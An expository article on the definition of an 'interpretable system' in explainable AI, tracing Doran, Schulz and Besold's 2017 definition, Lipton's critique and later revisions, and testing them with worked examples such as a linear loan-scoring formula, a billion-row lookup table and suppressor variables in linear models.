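# Interpretable systems: when a user can study and understand how inputs are mapped to outputs

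## The definition of an interpretable system and where it comes from

In artificial intelligence, an interpretable system is one whose user can follow how it turns an input into an output. The term is used in many senses in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions intelligible to people. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) gives a demanding definition, which requires that the user be able to see the system's workings and also study and understand the mathematics that leads from input to output. The paper is concerned with systems that predict, for instance, when an employee will quit or whether a person will commit a crime, where somebody may have to answer for a machine's decision.

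### Models, parameters and training

Such a system usually has a trained model at its centre. The model is a function that takes an input, such as facts about a person, and returns an output, such as a score or a yes or no. The function contains numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets them by running the model on past cases with known answers, measuring how far the outputs are from those answers, and changing the parameters to reduce the error. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the model then performs a definite calculation. The input-to-output mapping is the function that the model computes, together with the calculation that takes an input to its output.

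A linear model, the simplest case, multiplies each input by a parameter called a weight and adds up the results. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the number of late payments is above two. The result of each test determines which test comes next, until a branch ends in an output. Training picks both the tests and their cut-offs. A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applies a fixed non-linear function to it, for example one that replaces every negative number with zero. One unit is no harder to follow than a linear model, but the networks that dominate the field have many millions of parameters, as *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) notes, and large language models have far more.

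Suppose a bank uses a small linear model to decide on loans:

score = 2 × income − 3 × late payments + 1 × years at address

Income is in units of $10,000, and the bank approves any applicant who scores 5 or more. The weights 2, −3 and 1 are the parameters. Someone who earns $40,000, has two late payments on record and has lived at the same address for three years scores 8 − 6 + 3 = 5, so the bank approves the loan. With one more late payment, the score is 8 − 9 + 3 = 2, and the bank refuses. Anyone with the formula can also work out that $15,000 more in income or three more years at the address would have led to approval. The formula does not show how training produced the weight of −3 for a late payment. That depends on the training data and procedure, but a person can follow the mapping without knowing it.

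Real lenders use similar models. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) cites a technical report by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which trains its credit models by logistic regression. This method converts a weighted sum like the one above into a probability. The inputs include the number of late payments. FICO gave interpretability as a reason for choosing the method.

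### Lipton's complaint

FICO's reason depends on "interpretability" having a definite meaning, and Lipton argued that it did not have one. He observed that machine learning researchers kept calling some models interpretable and others not, but rarely said which property they meant. Either they shared a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims that rested on it only looked scientific. His reading of the literature favoured the second explanation, because the motives people gave for wanting interpretability differed and sometimes conflicted, as did the technical properties they offered as examples of it. He concluded that the word "holds no agreed upon meaning", yet conferences often published papers that used it "in a quasimathematical way".

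He proposed that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should first define the term. He began by separating transparency from post-hoc explanation. Transparency is some understanding of how a model works, and he distinguished three levels of it. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the model's behaviour that is produced after training and is separate from the model's own calculation.

Doran and colleagues quote the complaint and present their paper as a response to it. They credit a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, as the setting in which they developed the ideas. *Human-Like Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2017), the record of that week in May 2017, lists all three as participants. The seminar was about combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and logic, and it included a hackathon on explainability. In the autumn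 the paper, a short position paper containing an argument, a classification and one piece of empirical work, went to a workshop in Bari that one of its authors helped to run. Besold and Kutz (2018) edited the workshop's proceedings and put them online the following March as *Comprehensibility and Explanation in AI and ML 2017*.

### The word counts

For their empirical work, Doran and colleagues counted words in the proceedings of four conference series from 2007 to 2016: ACL for language processing, NIPS for neural networks and machine learning, ICCV/ECCV for computer vision, and COGSCI for cognitive science. They searched for strings of letters such as "explain", "explanation", "interpret" and "compreh", and adjusted the frequencies so that years and conferences of different sizes were comparable. They also drew word clouds from the terms that appeared unusually often within twenty words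 of a match.

COGSCI used the vocabulary of explanation far more than the other three. NIPS showed some emphasis on it in 2008 and a slight rise in 2016. Near these words, cognitive scientists wrote about participants, tasks and effects, while the other communities wrote about models and data. ACL papers also used "features", "examples" and "words" nearby, whereas NIPS papers used terms for methods, algorithms and results. The vision conferences fell somewhere between. Based on these findings, the paper distinguishes between researchers wanting to interpret how a system works and wanting to comprehend how one particular input led to its output.

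It is hard to see how the counts could support that distinction, since they measure how often people use a word, not whether they agree on its meaning, which was Lipton's question. Researchers could use "interpretable" often with one meaning or rarely with several. The matching is also crude, and the paper itself calls the search shallow. For example, "compreh" also matches "comprehensive", and "explain" matches "as we explain in the next section". The paper attributes the high figure at COGSCI to cognitive science's aim of explaining the mind. It omits the plots for "interpret" and "compreh" because they looked much like the plot for "explain", so the frequencies give no sign of two separate notions.

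The word clouds come closer to showing what the terms mean, but they may only reflect what each field writes about, since vision researchers will mention images near almost any word. There is also some doubt about what the corpus was. The abstract describes an analysis of paper titles, but the body of the paper describes whole proceedings, and a twenty-word window makes little sense in a title. These problems don't undermine the definition, which is a proposal about how to use a term and should be judged by whether it is clear and useful. They do mean that the authors devised the classification rather than finding it in the data.

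### The wording

Doran and colleagues define an interpretable system as one in which a user can not only see but also "study and understand how inputs are mathematically mapped to outputs". They add that the model has to be transparent and that the user needs "a level of understanding" of how the mapping works technically. Their example is a regression model, which a person can interpret by comparing its weights to see how much each input matters relative to the others.

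Under this definition, interpretability is a relation between a system and a user, so the same system could be interpretable to an engineer and not to a loan applicant. The paper evidently intends this, since it describes deep neural networks as unlikely to be interpretable "by most users" and treats a person's confidence in an interpretable system as depending on her own capability to understand the mapping. The user must understand the mapping itself, in its mathematical form. A true and helpful remark about the loan model, such as "late payments hurt you", does not meet the standard unless the user can also find the −3 and see what happens to it in the sum.

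The definition does not specify how much understanding is enough. "A level of understanding" could mean being able to recompute one score by hand, predict how the score would change if an input changed, or notice that the model will approve someone it should refuse.

### Opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems

Doran and colleagues give this definition alongside two others. One is of an opaque system, in which the mechanisms that map inputs to outputs are invisible to the user. Such a system works as an oracle, making predictions without indicating how or why. If the bank's applicants are told only "refused", the loan model is opaque to them, even though it is simple. Doran and colleagues describe two ways a system can be opaque. A company may license its software to others and keep the workings secret. Or the system may be a genuine black box, where somebody can inspect the algorithm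 or the code and still gain no insight into how it gets from input to output. The mechanisms of a black box are not literally invisible, but the broader use of the word is deliberate, so that a system still counts as opaque if its owner has merely published the files.

A comprehensible system emits symbols along with its output, most often words but also pictures, that let the user reason about how the output relates to the input. If the bank's refusal letter also included the words "late payments", the system would be comprehensible to some degree, whatever model it used. The authors call comprehensibility a graded notion because users find some symbols easier to put together than others. They do not say the same of interpretability, although the phrase "a level of understanding" suggests that it also has degrees.

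Interpretable and comprehensible systems improve on opaque ones independently, and a comprehensible system can remain opaque in its workings. Later writers have sometimes blurred this distinction. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey, repeats the three classes but describes comprehensible systems as going "beyond mere interpretation", as though a system had to be interpretable first. Nothing in the 2017 paper supports that order. The paper illustrates the distinction with a doctor. She resembles a comprehensible system when she gives a patient a diagnosis and a few high-level indicators from the tests without explaining how the tests work. To a colleague, she can outline the technical reasoning that leads from symptoms and results to the diagnosis, and the colleague can check it, as an analyst checks a model. Which explanation is preferable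 depends on the listener's background and purpose.

Doran and colleagues argue that both kinds of system enable explanations without providing any, because a person still has to do the reasoning. Even explicit rules show how a decision was made but not why. Two analysts with different background knowledge may look at the same weights or symbols and explain the model's decision differently. So they propose a fourth class, truly explainable systems, which would produce their own line of reasoning in terms of features that people recognise. Their sketch adds a reasoning engine to a comprehensible system. The engine looks up the system's symbols in a store of knowledge about how the corresponding concepts relate, and deduces a connection to the decision. In their example, the symbols name objects in a photograph, and the stored knowledge would link those objects to a factory.

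This was a research programme, in keeping with the theme of the Dagstuhl week, and the paper reports no working system. Its goal also differs from interpretability. The engine reasons about symbols, and unless something ties those symbols to the model's calculation, a system could produce a valid deduction while its mapping from inputs to outputs stayed hidden.

### The restatement of 2018

Besold, one of the three authors, revised the definition a year later. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) repeats the classes almost word for word, but adds "given potentially required expertise, resources, or tools" in parentheses before the verb "understand". It does not add this condition to seeing or studying.

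With this insertion, Besold and Uckelman acknowledge that understanding a system depends on the user, who may need years of training and the help of software. This is hard to deny, since even the loan formula means nothing to a person who cannot read a formula. But they set no limit on the expertise or the tools, and the word "potentially" shifts the test from the users a system has to users it might have. The 2017 remark about neural networks concerned most users. Under the 2018 wording, a network that most users cannot understand might still count as interpretable if a specialist with the right tools could understand it. Besold and Uckelman do not draw this conclusion themselves, and they describe deep-learning methods as hardly interpretable even for individual decisions. Their wording still allows it, however, so whether a network qualifies depends partly on what tools exist at the time.

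They also borrow a list of the sources of opacity from the scholar Jenna Burrell, which helps show which kinds of opacity the parenthesis addresses. A system may be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because the person looking at it lacks technical skills, or because calculations in very many dimensions do not fit the scale of human reasoning. Expertise makes up for a lack of skills, and resources and tools might help with scale. None of these removes secrecy, so a secret system still fails the unqualified requirement that a user can "see" how inputs are mapped to outputs.

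Philosophers of science had already defined opacity relative to a person. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) adopts Paul Humphreys's account, on which a system can be opaque only to a particular agent at a particular time. It is opaque to that agent if the agent does not then know everything about it that is relevant to knowledge. Interpretability in the 2018 parenthesis is similar, though Besold and Uckelman leave open the agent and the time, which Humphreys specifies.

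Besold and Uckelman acknowledge that a system can meet this definition without helping the end user. Regression models often serve as prime examples of interpretable systems, they write, but in such cases the word refers almost exclusively to a mathematical property. Domain experts can draw knowledge from the model, but the person subject to the decision gets no explanation she can use. Their opening example is a refused loan. "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason why the bank turned the applicant down, but it explains nothing to her, because on their account an explanation has to bear on the purpose of her question and leave her able to act in a more informed way. A bank could therefore use a model that fully satisfies the definition for its own analysts and still send every applicant a letter that doesn't explain the decision.

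The definition also did not settle how its own authors would use the word. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021), a review that Besold co-wrote, reports that the definition of explainability was still under discussion. It often uses "interpretable model" for a surrogate model, which is a simpler model fitted to imitate a black box. By the 2017 wording, the surrogate may well be interpretable, since a user can study its mapping, but the black box that makes the decisions is not.

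## What it takes to see, study and understand a mapping

### Seeing

A user sees a mapping when she has access to the form of the calculation and the values of its parameters, which together determine the output. For the loan model, these are one line of arithmetic, three weights and the cut-off of 5. She doesn't need the training data, because the model would still give the same scores if the bank lost them all.

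Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank with real consequences for people, including spam filters, fraud detection, search engines and credit scoring. These sources are secrecy, lack of technical skill, and scale. Access removes only secrecy, as when a bank publishes its credit-scoring formula. A course or a friend's help can make up for an applicant's lack of technical skill, but neither publication nor teaching does much about scale.

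Even an expert with access to every parameter of a very large model cannot follow the model by reading them. In October 2026 the French company Mistral put the weights of a model with about a trillion parameters on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon's Ergo, another open model, has 1.1 trillion parameters and is a 2.22-terabyte download at two bytes per parameter, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. Anyone with enough disk space can look up any parameter in either model, but reading all of Ergo's at one per second, without sleeping, would take about 35,000 years.

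*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) takes up Burrell's point that opacity can depend on the user as well as the system. It adds that technical illiteracy is not the only human limit, because a model may have too many weights and connections for even competent people to examine. If developers retrain a system every few weeks or months, a new version may also replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it. According to Stanciuc, Mistral gave Large 4 three extra weeks of training before its release. Any such round of training changes the parameters and so produces a new mapping to study.

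Wood and Rebera call this opacity in practice. They reserve opacity in principle for systems that no human is in a position to understand, for example because the mathematics behind them is not yet known or because their layers have no meaning that people can identify. They consider every system based on neural networks opaque in both ways, partly because machine learning systems set some of their own program without a person overseeing it. But that reason would also apply to the loan formula, whose −3 was set by training and is easy to follow. Wood and Rebera also exempt small trained models, which suggests that opacity here depends on size and entanglement rather than on the origin of the parameters. "In principle" is also too strong when the obstacle is something people do not know yet, since they may find it out.

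On Doran and colleagues' terms, a public network that nobody can follow is still a black box, and so still opaque.

### Studying

To study a mapping is to work things out from it that nobody has written down. Suppose an applicant's income changes by ΔI (in units of $10,000), her late payments by ΔL and her years at the address by ΔY. Her score then changes by

2ΔI − 3ΔL + ΔY.

With one more late payment (ΔL = 1) and no change in years at the address (ΔY = 0), the total change is zero when 2ΔI = 3. This gives ΔI = 1.5, so $15,000 more income offsets one late payment. Three more years at the address would also offset it, as would $10,000 more income and one more year. The calculation doesn't depend on the applicant's starting values, so these trade-offs are the same for everyone.

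The same expression shows which changes reverse a decision. A refused applicant with score *s* needs at least 5 − *s* more points, and an approved applicant can lose up to *s* − 5 points and stay approved. For example, an applicant with an income of $50,000, two late payments and three years at her address scores 10 − 6 + 3 = 7. She would still be approved if her income fell by $10,000, but one more late payment would lower her score to 4 and the bank would refuse her.

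Studying the weights can also reveal cases that have not yet come up among applicants. A person with no income, no late payments and five years at the same address scores exactly 5, so the bank lends to her. An analyst can work this out from the weights in a minute, but a test on past applicants would miss it if none of them fit that description.

The loan formula is unusually easy to study. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the public sector from the Alan Turing Institute, names three properties that make a simple regression transparent. It is linear, so a change in an input changes the output at a constant rate. It is monotonic, so raising an input always pushes the output the same way. In Leslie's example, a monotonic hiring model will never reject a candidate while selecting an otherwise identical one with a lower exam score. The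 regression is also not complex, with few inputs, few interactions between them and a function simple enough for a person to see what each part does.

Interactions between variables are the biggest obstacle to understanding a mapping. *Can everyday AI be ethical* (2018), a paper in French on the fairness of algorithms, calls a decision interpretable if one can relate the values of particular variables to their consequences for the score and so for the decision. This isn't possible with many interactions, because a high value of one variable may push the decision either way, depending on another variable that nobody can identify. Suppose the bank changed its formula so that each year at the address added a point for applicants with a clean record and subtracted a point for everyone else. A year would no longer have a single effect on the score. An analyst could account for this one interaction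 by adding a condition, but thirty inputs can form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, each of which could have its own effect.

The French paper reserves a weaker word, *explicable*, for decisions where one can only identify the variables that mattered most, perhaps with a figure for their importance. Such an explanation might rank late payments first and income second, but no one could derive the $15,000 from that ranking.

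### Understanding

The definition needs the word "understand" because a person can study a model for a year and learn little. Doran and colleagues do not define the word, but Lipton's three levels of transparency, published the year before, are the obvious candidates for what it might require.

A model is simulatable in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Lipton also says that a person given the input and the parameters should be able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but points out that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity spans only several orders of magnitude. The test is therefore precise enough for extreme cases. A person can calculate the loan score by hand in less than a minute. According to eTeknix, Ergo uses only a small part of its parameters for each token (a word or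 a piece of one). If that part were one per cent, a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 350 years per token. The loan score would pass and Ergo would fail whether the limit was ten minutes or a month.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree stands for all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. This excludes models whose inputs mean nothing to people. If the loan formula were given as 2*a* − 3*b* + *c*, without labels, a user could still follow every derivation above and prove that one and a half units of *a* offset one unit of *b*, but she could not notice that the bank was lending to people without an income. The formula would still seem to fit the description "mathematically mapped", though Doran and colleagues' example of comparing weights makes little sense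 unless she knows what the features are.

Lipton warns against trusting explanations of a model's parts too far. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Similarly, a late payment contributes −3 in a model that also contains income and years at the address, but that number might change if the bank added a fourth input. The −3 describes the calculation exactly, but it could be badly wrong as a description of how late payers behave. The definition concerns only the calculation, so a user may fully understand the mapping and still be misled about borrowers.

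Lipton's term "algorithmic transparency" concerns training. For linear models, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but one cannot prove this for deep networks. The definition of an interpretable system does not require such a proof. Knowing that training will reach a single set of weights does not tell a user what those weights are, and a user who has the weights can follow the mapping without the proof.

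Later surveys kept Lipton's three terms but changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency. In Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, it is the user's ability to understand the process by which a model produces any given output from its input. In that survey, every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. A decomposable model must have parts that a person can understand without additional tools. The main condition for algorithmic transparency is that people can explore the model fully by mathematical methods. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, call mathematical inspection the only requirement. Their example is a model that classifies a new case by finding the most similar known case and copying its class. In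 their comparison, a linear regression with a few readable inputs is simulatable, while one whose variables and interactions nobody can analyse without mathematical tools is only algorithmically transparent.

Mathematical inspection is the weakest grade of transparency in both surveys, and it is easy to confuse with Doran and colleagues' 2017 definition of interpretable systems. The abstract of their paper describes these as systems whose mechanisms users can "mathematically analyze", and omits the verb "understand". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues summarise the definition in nearly the same words and treat it as already covered by their own scheme. A model could meet the standard in that summary without anyone understanding it. Under the full definition in the body of Doran and colleagues' paper, users must be able to understand the mapping as well as study it, where "study" covers mathematical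 analysis.

The weakest grade of transparency is also less clear than it looks. Both surveys deny it to deep networks because the error surface, which shows how the error varies with the parameters, is too complicated to observe in full, so training can only approximate the best solution. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues argue that a user who understands a linear model's error surface can understand how the model will act in every situation. But the loan model's error surface would only show which three weights best fit the past cases. To learn what the model does with a particular applicant, a user needs the weights themselves. And if the only requirement is that the model can be inspected mathematically, a deep network seems to qualify, since its formula is explicit and anyone with a computer can calculate how fast the output changes with each input. So either deep networks have the weakest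 grade of transparency, or that grade requires more than the surveys state.

Lipton and the surveys describe understanding in terms of models, whereas philosophers have tended to start from the person. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, report that many philosophers treat understanding as a grasp of relationships, such as those between the elements of a theory, and define "grasp" as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an event happened can follow an explanation of it, restate it in her own words, and say what would have happened in a slightly different case. Speith and colleagues draw on this work and on psychology to derive six groups of abilities for understanding AI systems, ordered roughly from less to more demanding: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting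 outputs, intervening to change them, explaining how they come about, and designing a system of that kind.

Several of the six do not require access to the mapping. In Speith and colleagues' running example, a system ranks job applicants for a hiring manager. The manager can recognise that an applicant named April is in tenth place without knowing anything else about the system. A recruitment consultant may predict from experience that the system will rank April highly, and Speith and colleagues accept that people can learn to make such predictions from pairs of inputs and outputs alone. The consultant would not satisfy the definition, even if her predictions were accurate, because she cannot show how April's details lead to April's rank.

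A complete explanation comes closest to what Doran and colleagues want. According to Speith and colleagues, a complete explanation of a decision tree describes the nodes, how they are organised and how they interact to produce the outputs, and a person who can give one has in effect a design for the system. They add that an explanation of a neural network might have to cover how the inputs and the learned weights interact, but not how machine code carries out the arithmetic. The word "mathematically" in the definition sets a similar limit on detail, since the bank's analyst needs to know the weighted sum but doesn't need to know how the chip computes it.

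### A table with a billion rows

Mathematicians often identify a function with the complete set of its input-output pairs. On that view, two programs that always give the same outputs compute the same function, even if they use different procedures. The definition of an interpretable system seems to cover the procedure as well as the pairs, because it refers to *how* inputs are mapped. A lookup table is a useful test case because its pairs and its procedure coincide.

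Suppose the bank drops its formula and asks every applicant thirty yes/no questions. It publishes a table with one row for each possible set of answers and the decision for that set. The table has 2³⁰ rows, or 1,073,741,824. At one bit each, the decisions take up 134 megabytes, which fits on a phone. If the rows are in order, a clerk can find an applicant's row in thirty steps, since each answer halves the number of rows left to search.

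The table does surprisingly well on the levels of transparency. It appears to be decomposable, since its inputs are plain questions and each row is a rule that a child could read. The procedure is to find the row and read the decision, which is even simpler than the nearest-case method in Belle and Papantonis's example. Lipton noticed that a decision tree can grow much faster than the time it takes to reach a prediction, and he suggested that there might be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the work that a single prediction takes. The table is simulatable only in the second sense, because the clerk can simulate any prediction in under a minute but would need 34 years to read the whole table at one row per second.

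A user of the table can answer some of the questions that study is meant to answer. A refused applicant can look up thirty other rows to learn which single answer would reverse the decision, and 435 more to check every pair of answers. General questions can take far more work. To establish that question 7 never affects a decision, somebody has to compare 536,870,912 pairs of rows that differ only in the answer to question 7. If the same decisions came from a weighted sum with thirty weights, the user would only need to see that the seventh weight is zero.

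Everything in the table is visible and the procedure is trivial, but the user can say almost nothing about how the bank treats its applicants in general. The table is probably not an interpretable system, though it would be if "understand how inputs are mapped" meant only understanding the procedure. Doran and colleagues illustrate interpretation with the relative importance of the features in a regression, which is a fact about the whole mapping, and no row of the table contains such a fact. The comparison with the weighted sum also shows that interpretability cannot be a property of the function as a set of input-output pairs, because two systems can agree on every applicant and a person may still understand only one of them.

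Sometimes a table has a pattern that its reader has not found. If the rule is to approve anyone who answers yes at least sixteen times, for example, one sentence could replace a billion rows. Most tables can't be shortened like this. There are 2 to the power of 2³⁰ possible columns of decisions, and fewer than 2ᵏ descriptions shorter than *k* bits, so less than one column in 2¹⁰⁰ has a description even 101 bits shorter than the column itself. This is true whatever language the descriptions are written in, so for nearly every table there is no summary for even a clever reader to find. Trained models are not picked at random from all possible tables, and their parameters usually take up far less room than a table of their outputs would. The parameters are then a shorter description of the table, but there may still be no description short enough for a person to understand.

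### The case against visibility alone

The table makes it possible to set out the argument for requiring more than access. It has three premises:

1. To understand how a system maps inputs to outputs, a person must be able to answer general questions about the mapping, such as which inputs matter and what would reverse a decision.
2. For some systems, nobody with a human amount of time and memory can get those answers from the calculation and parameters, even when both are in full view.
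3. The user in the definition is a person with human limits.

A user can therefore see a whole mapping without understanding it, so a system can be visible but not interpretable. The table supports the claim about human limits, and a public network with a trillion parameters currently does too.

Leslie sets out a serious reply, which he calls the "mathematical glass box". Even a deep network with a hundred million parameters is a closed system of computable operations that applies fixed rules to inputs to determine outputs. Each step is a simple operation, such as multiplication or addition, that anyone who has been to school can understand, and nothing else happens inside the model. Leslie grants that every machine learning model is fully intelligible in this restricted sense. A defender of visibility could say that anyone who asks for more wants a story about the model on top of the facts.

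According to Leslie, formal intelligibility establishes that a model follows fixed operations, but gives little idea of how or why its components turned particular inputs into a particular output. That requires what he calls a semantic explanation, which states the role of each component in producing the output. In a regression with one input, the coefficient has an obvious role because it is the rate at which the output changes with the input. In a model with very many inputs and a complicated function, the effect of each input depends so heavily on the values of the others that the components' roles become extremely hard to make out.

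This seems right as far as it goes, but the table shows that the flaw in the reply is to infer that a person who can understand every step can also understand the whole. She can understand each row perfectly and still have no idea whether question 7 matters, because that depends on half a billion pairs of rows.

A stronger defence of the glass box is that some networks may be like the random tables, with no account of their behaviour much shorter than the calculation itself. A semantic explanation would then have no roles to describe, and a person who had seen the calculation would have missed nothing. This may well be true of some models, and whether it is true of a given network is an empirical question. But the lack of a shorter account explains why no one can interpret those models and does not make them interpretable, an outcome that a definition has to allow for. If formal intelligibility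 were enough, every published program would be interpretable and only secrecy could make a system opaque, which would leave no room for Doran and colleagues' black boxes.

The distinction between seeing and understanding a mapping depends on the user having human limits. A reasoner with unlimited time and perfect memory could answer any question about the billion-row table or the trillion-parameter network, so seeing the mapping would amount to understanding it, and the definition would not need the three verbs "see", "study" and "understand". Since Doran and colleagues used all three and judged deep networks by what most users could manage, they must have had ordinary people in mind.

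### Whose understanding counts

Ordinary people still differ a great deal, and the phrase "a user" does not specify which of them must understand the mapping. It could mean at least one user. A model would then count as interpretable for everyone once a single specialist understood it, even if the loan officer who relied on it did not. It could also mean most users, as the 2017 remark about neural networks suggests. In that case, a model that hospital statisticians use and understand perfectly might not count as interpretable because the hospital's patients cannot understand it.

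A claim that a system is interpretable should be treated as incomplete until somebody names the user and her purpose. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainability. They accept that logistic regression meets all three levels of transparency, but also that people without training may still need pictures to make sense of it. Speith and colleagues go further and describe the abilities that each role requires. When the hiring system rejects April, she needs to assess whether a protected attribute such as her sex influenced the result. An outside auditor has to predict that the system's outputs will keep meeting a chosen standard of fairness, and if they do not, a developer must know how to change the system. Speith and colleagues object to the phrase "sufficient understanding" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act because what suffices depends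 on who wants to understand which aspect of the system, and why.

The user in the 2017 definition is most naturally the person who has to answer for the system's decisions, since Doran and colleagues begin their paper with such a person. In the bank, that would be the credit analyst. The applicant is affected by the mapping but does not usually use it, and the definition does not entitle her to understand it.

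The analyst will not work with pencil and paper, so it matters which tools she may use. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues rule out additional tools for decomposable models, while Besold and Uckelman's 2018 wording allows any tools that understanding may require. Both positions have problems. A ban on tools would exclude a user who checks the loan formula with a calculator. With no limit at all, the model itself would count as a tool, and every user who could run it could predict its outputs perfectly.

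The billion-row table suggests that a tool contributes to understanding when it produces a statement about the mapping that the user can keep in mind and apply to new cases. A laptop can compare all 536,870,912 pairs of rows that differ only in question 7 in a few seconds and report that the question never changes a decision. The analyst can reason from this general fact, for example by advising the bank to stop asking the question. When she uses the same laptop to look up one applicant's row, she learns only that applicant's decision. Even with the general fact, she still doesn't know why question 7 never matters, and she has to trust the program that reported it.

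Dividing the work among a team raises a similar problem. Suppose the bank divides the table among 1,024 readers according to the answers to ten questions, not including question 7. Each reader gets 1,048,576 rows, which take about twelve days to read at a row a second, not counting time for comparisons. Every pair of rows that differ only on question 7 goes to the same reader, so each reader can determine whether it matters in her share. If they all find that it never does, their reports combine into one sentence, and the analyst understands that much of the mapping. If question 7 matters under different conditions in different shares, the analyst receives 1,024 reports full of exceptions and still has to find the pattern in them, even though the team has examined every row.

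## Common models tested against the definition

Doran and colleagues list regression, support vector machines, decision trees, analysis of variance and clustering as common examples of interpretable models, but require clustering to use an interpretable measure of similarity. They give reasons only for regression and linear classifiers, in two sentences. We can check the whole list with a test based on the billion-row table. Suppose the bank's analyst has a model's full calculation and every parameter. How much work does she need to account for one applicant's decision, and how much to answer a general question, such as how changing one input affects the score?

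### Weights as measures of importance

For regression, Doran and colleagues rely on the claim that the weights show each input's relative importance. The claim is still standard. According to *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025), a linear model is directly interpretable because each input's weight quantifies its contribution. By this reading, the loan formula ranks late payments first (3), income second (2) and years at the address last (1).

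That ranking depends on the units. If the bank recorded income in dollars instead of tens of thousands of dollars, the weight would be 0.0002 and income would drop to last place, although every applicant would get the same score as before. A common remedy is to multiply each weight by the input's standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies among applicants. If the standard deviations are $20,000, half a late payment and six years, the products are 4, 1.5 and 6, so years at the address now come first. In a town where the standard deviation for years is only one, they come last again. The analyst can read the exact effect of any change in the inputs from the formula alone, but importance in this sense also depends on the population.

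Overlapping inputs make the weights harder to interpret. Suppose the bank adds a second income figure, taken from tax returns, and the two figures agree for every past applicant. For those applicants, the term 2 × declared income gives the same scores as 1 × declared + 1 × taxed, or as 5 × declared − 3 × taxed. All three fit the past cases equally well, so some detail of the training procedure determines which one the bank gets. An analyst who found the −3 might conclude that the bank penalises people for the income on their tax returns. Raising the taxed figure alone does lower the score in that formula, but no past applicant had two different figures. The scores would differ for someone who declares $60,000 and was taxed on $40,000. Her income earns her 12 points under the original term and 18 under the version with the −3.

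Lipton's vaccination weight, whose sign depends on which other inputs the model has, is a milder case of the same thing. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 old people are vaccinated, and 20 per cent of them catch flu, against 30 per cent of the other 200. Of 1,000 young people, 200 are vaccinated, and 2 per cent of them catch flu, against 5 per cent of the rest. Vaccinated people catch flu less often in both groups. But overall, 164 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch it and only 100 of the 1,000 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. A linear model with vaccination as its only input gives it a weight of +6.4 percentage points. Adding age as a second input changes the weight to −6.5, though each weight is correct for its own model.

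### An input with a large weight and no information

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described inputs that deserve a large weight although they carry no information about what the model predicts. Brain researchers often train a linear classifier on readings from many sensors and then inspect the weights to find out which regions a task involves. Suppose one sensor picks up the signal of interest together with a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the disturbance:

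x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

Since x₁ − x₂ = signal, the best weights, 1 and −1, recover the signal perfectly. The weights are equal in size, yet x₂ alone contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor.

A suppressor can get the larger weight. Haufe and colleagues simulated two conditions that differed in the average value of x₁ but not of x₂. Alone, x₁ had a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and x₂ only 0.04. The best linear combination reached a correlation of 0.92 and gave x₂ twice the weight of x₁, because the two readings had correlated noise and x₂ helped cancel the noise in x₁. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut and removes the wrong tissue.

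*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example of how a linear model can be misread. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of the blood marker that reveals it differs by sex. A good model corrects for this difference by giving sex a weight, and a clinician who sees the weight may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. Wilming and colleagues think such examples refute the widespread view that linear models are easy to interpret.

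This goes too far under Doran and colleagues' definition of interpretation, which concerns only the calculation. Wilming and colleagues themselves distinguish inputs that influence a model's decision (in a linear model, those with non-zero weights) from inputs that are statistically related to what is being predicted. The suppressor belongs only to the first group, so its −1 is no harder to understand than the −3 for a late payment.

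The suppressor does undermine the idea that weights show how important inputs are, even to the model. When the noise rises by one unit, x₁ and x₂ both rise by one and the output doesn't change, so in practice the output never varies with x₂, despite its weight. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) concludes that cases like this make it unclear what it means for a model to "use" an input. It points out that a hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute, such as sex, may be exploiting the attribute, or may be subtracting its influence from the other inputs so that the output no longer depends on it. An auditor can't tell which from the formula alone, because the answer also depends on how the inputs vary together among real candidates.

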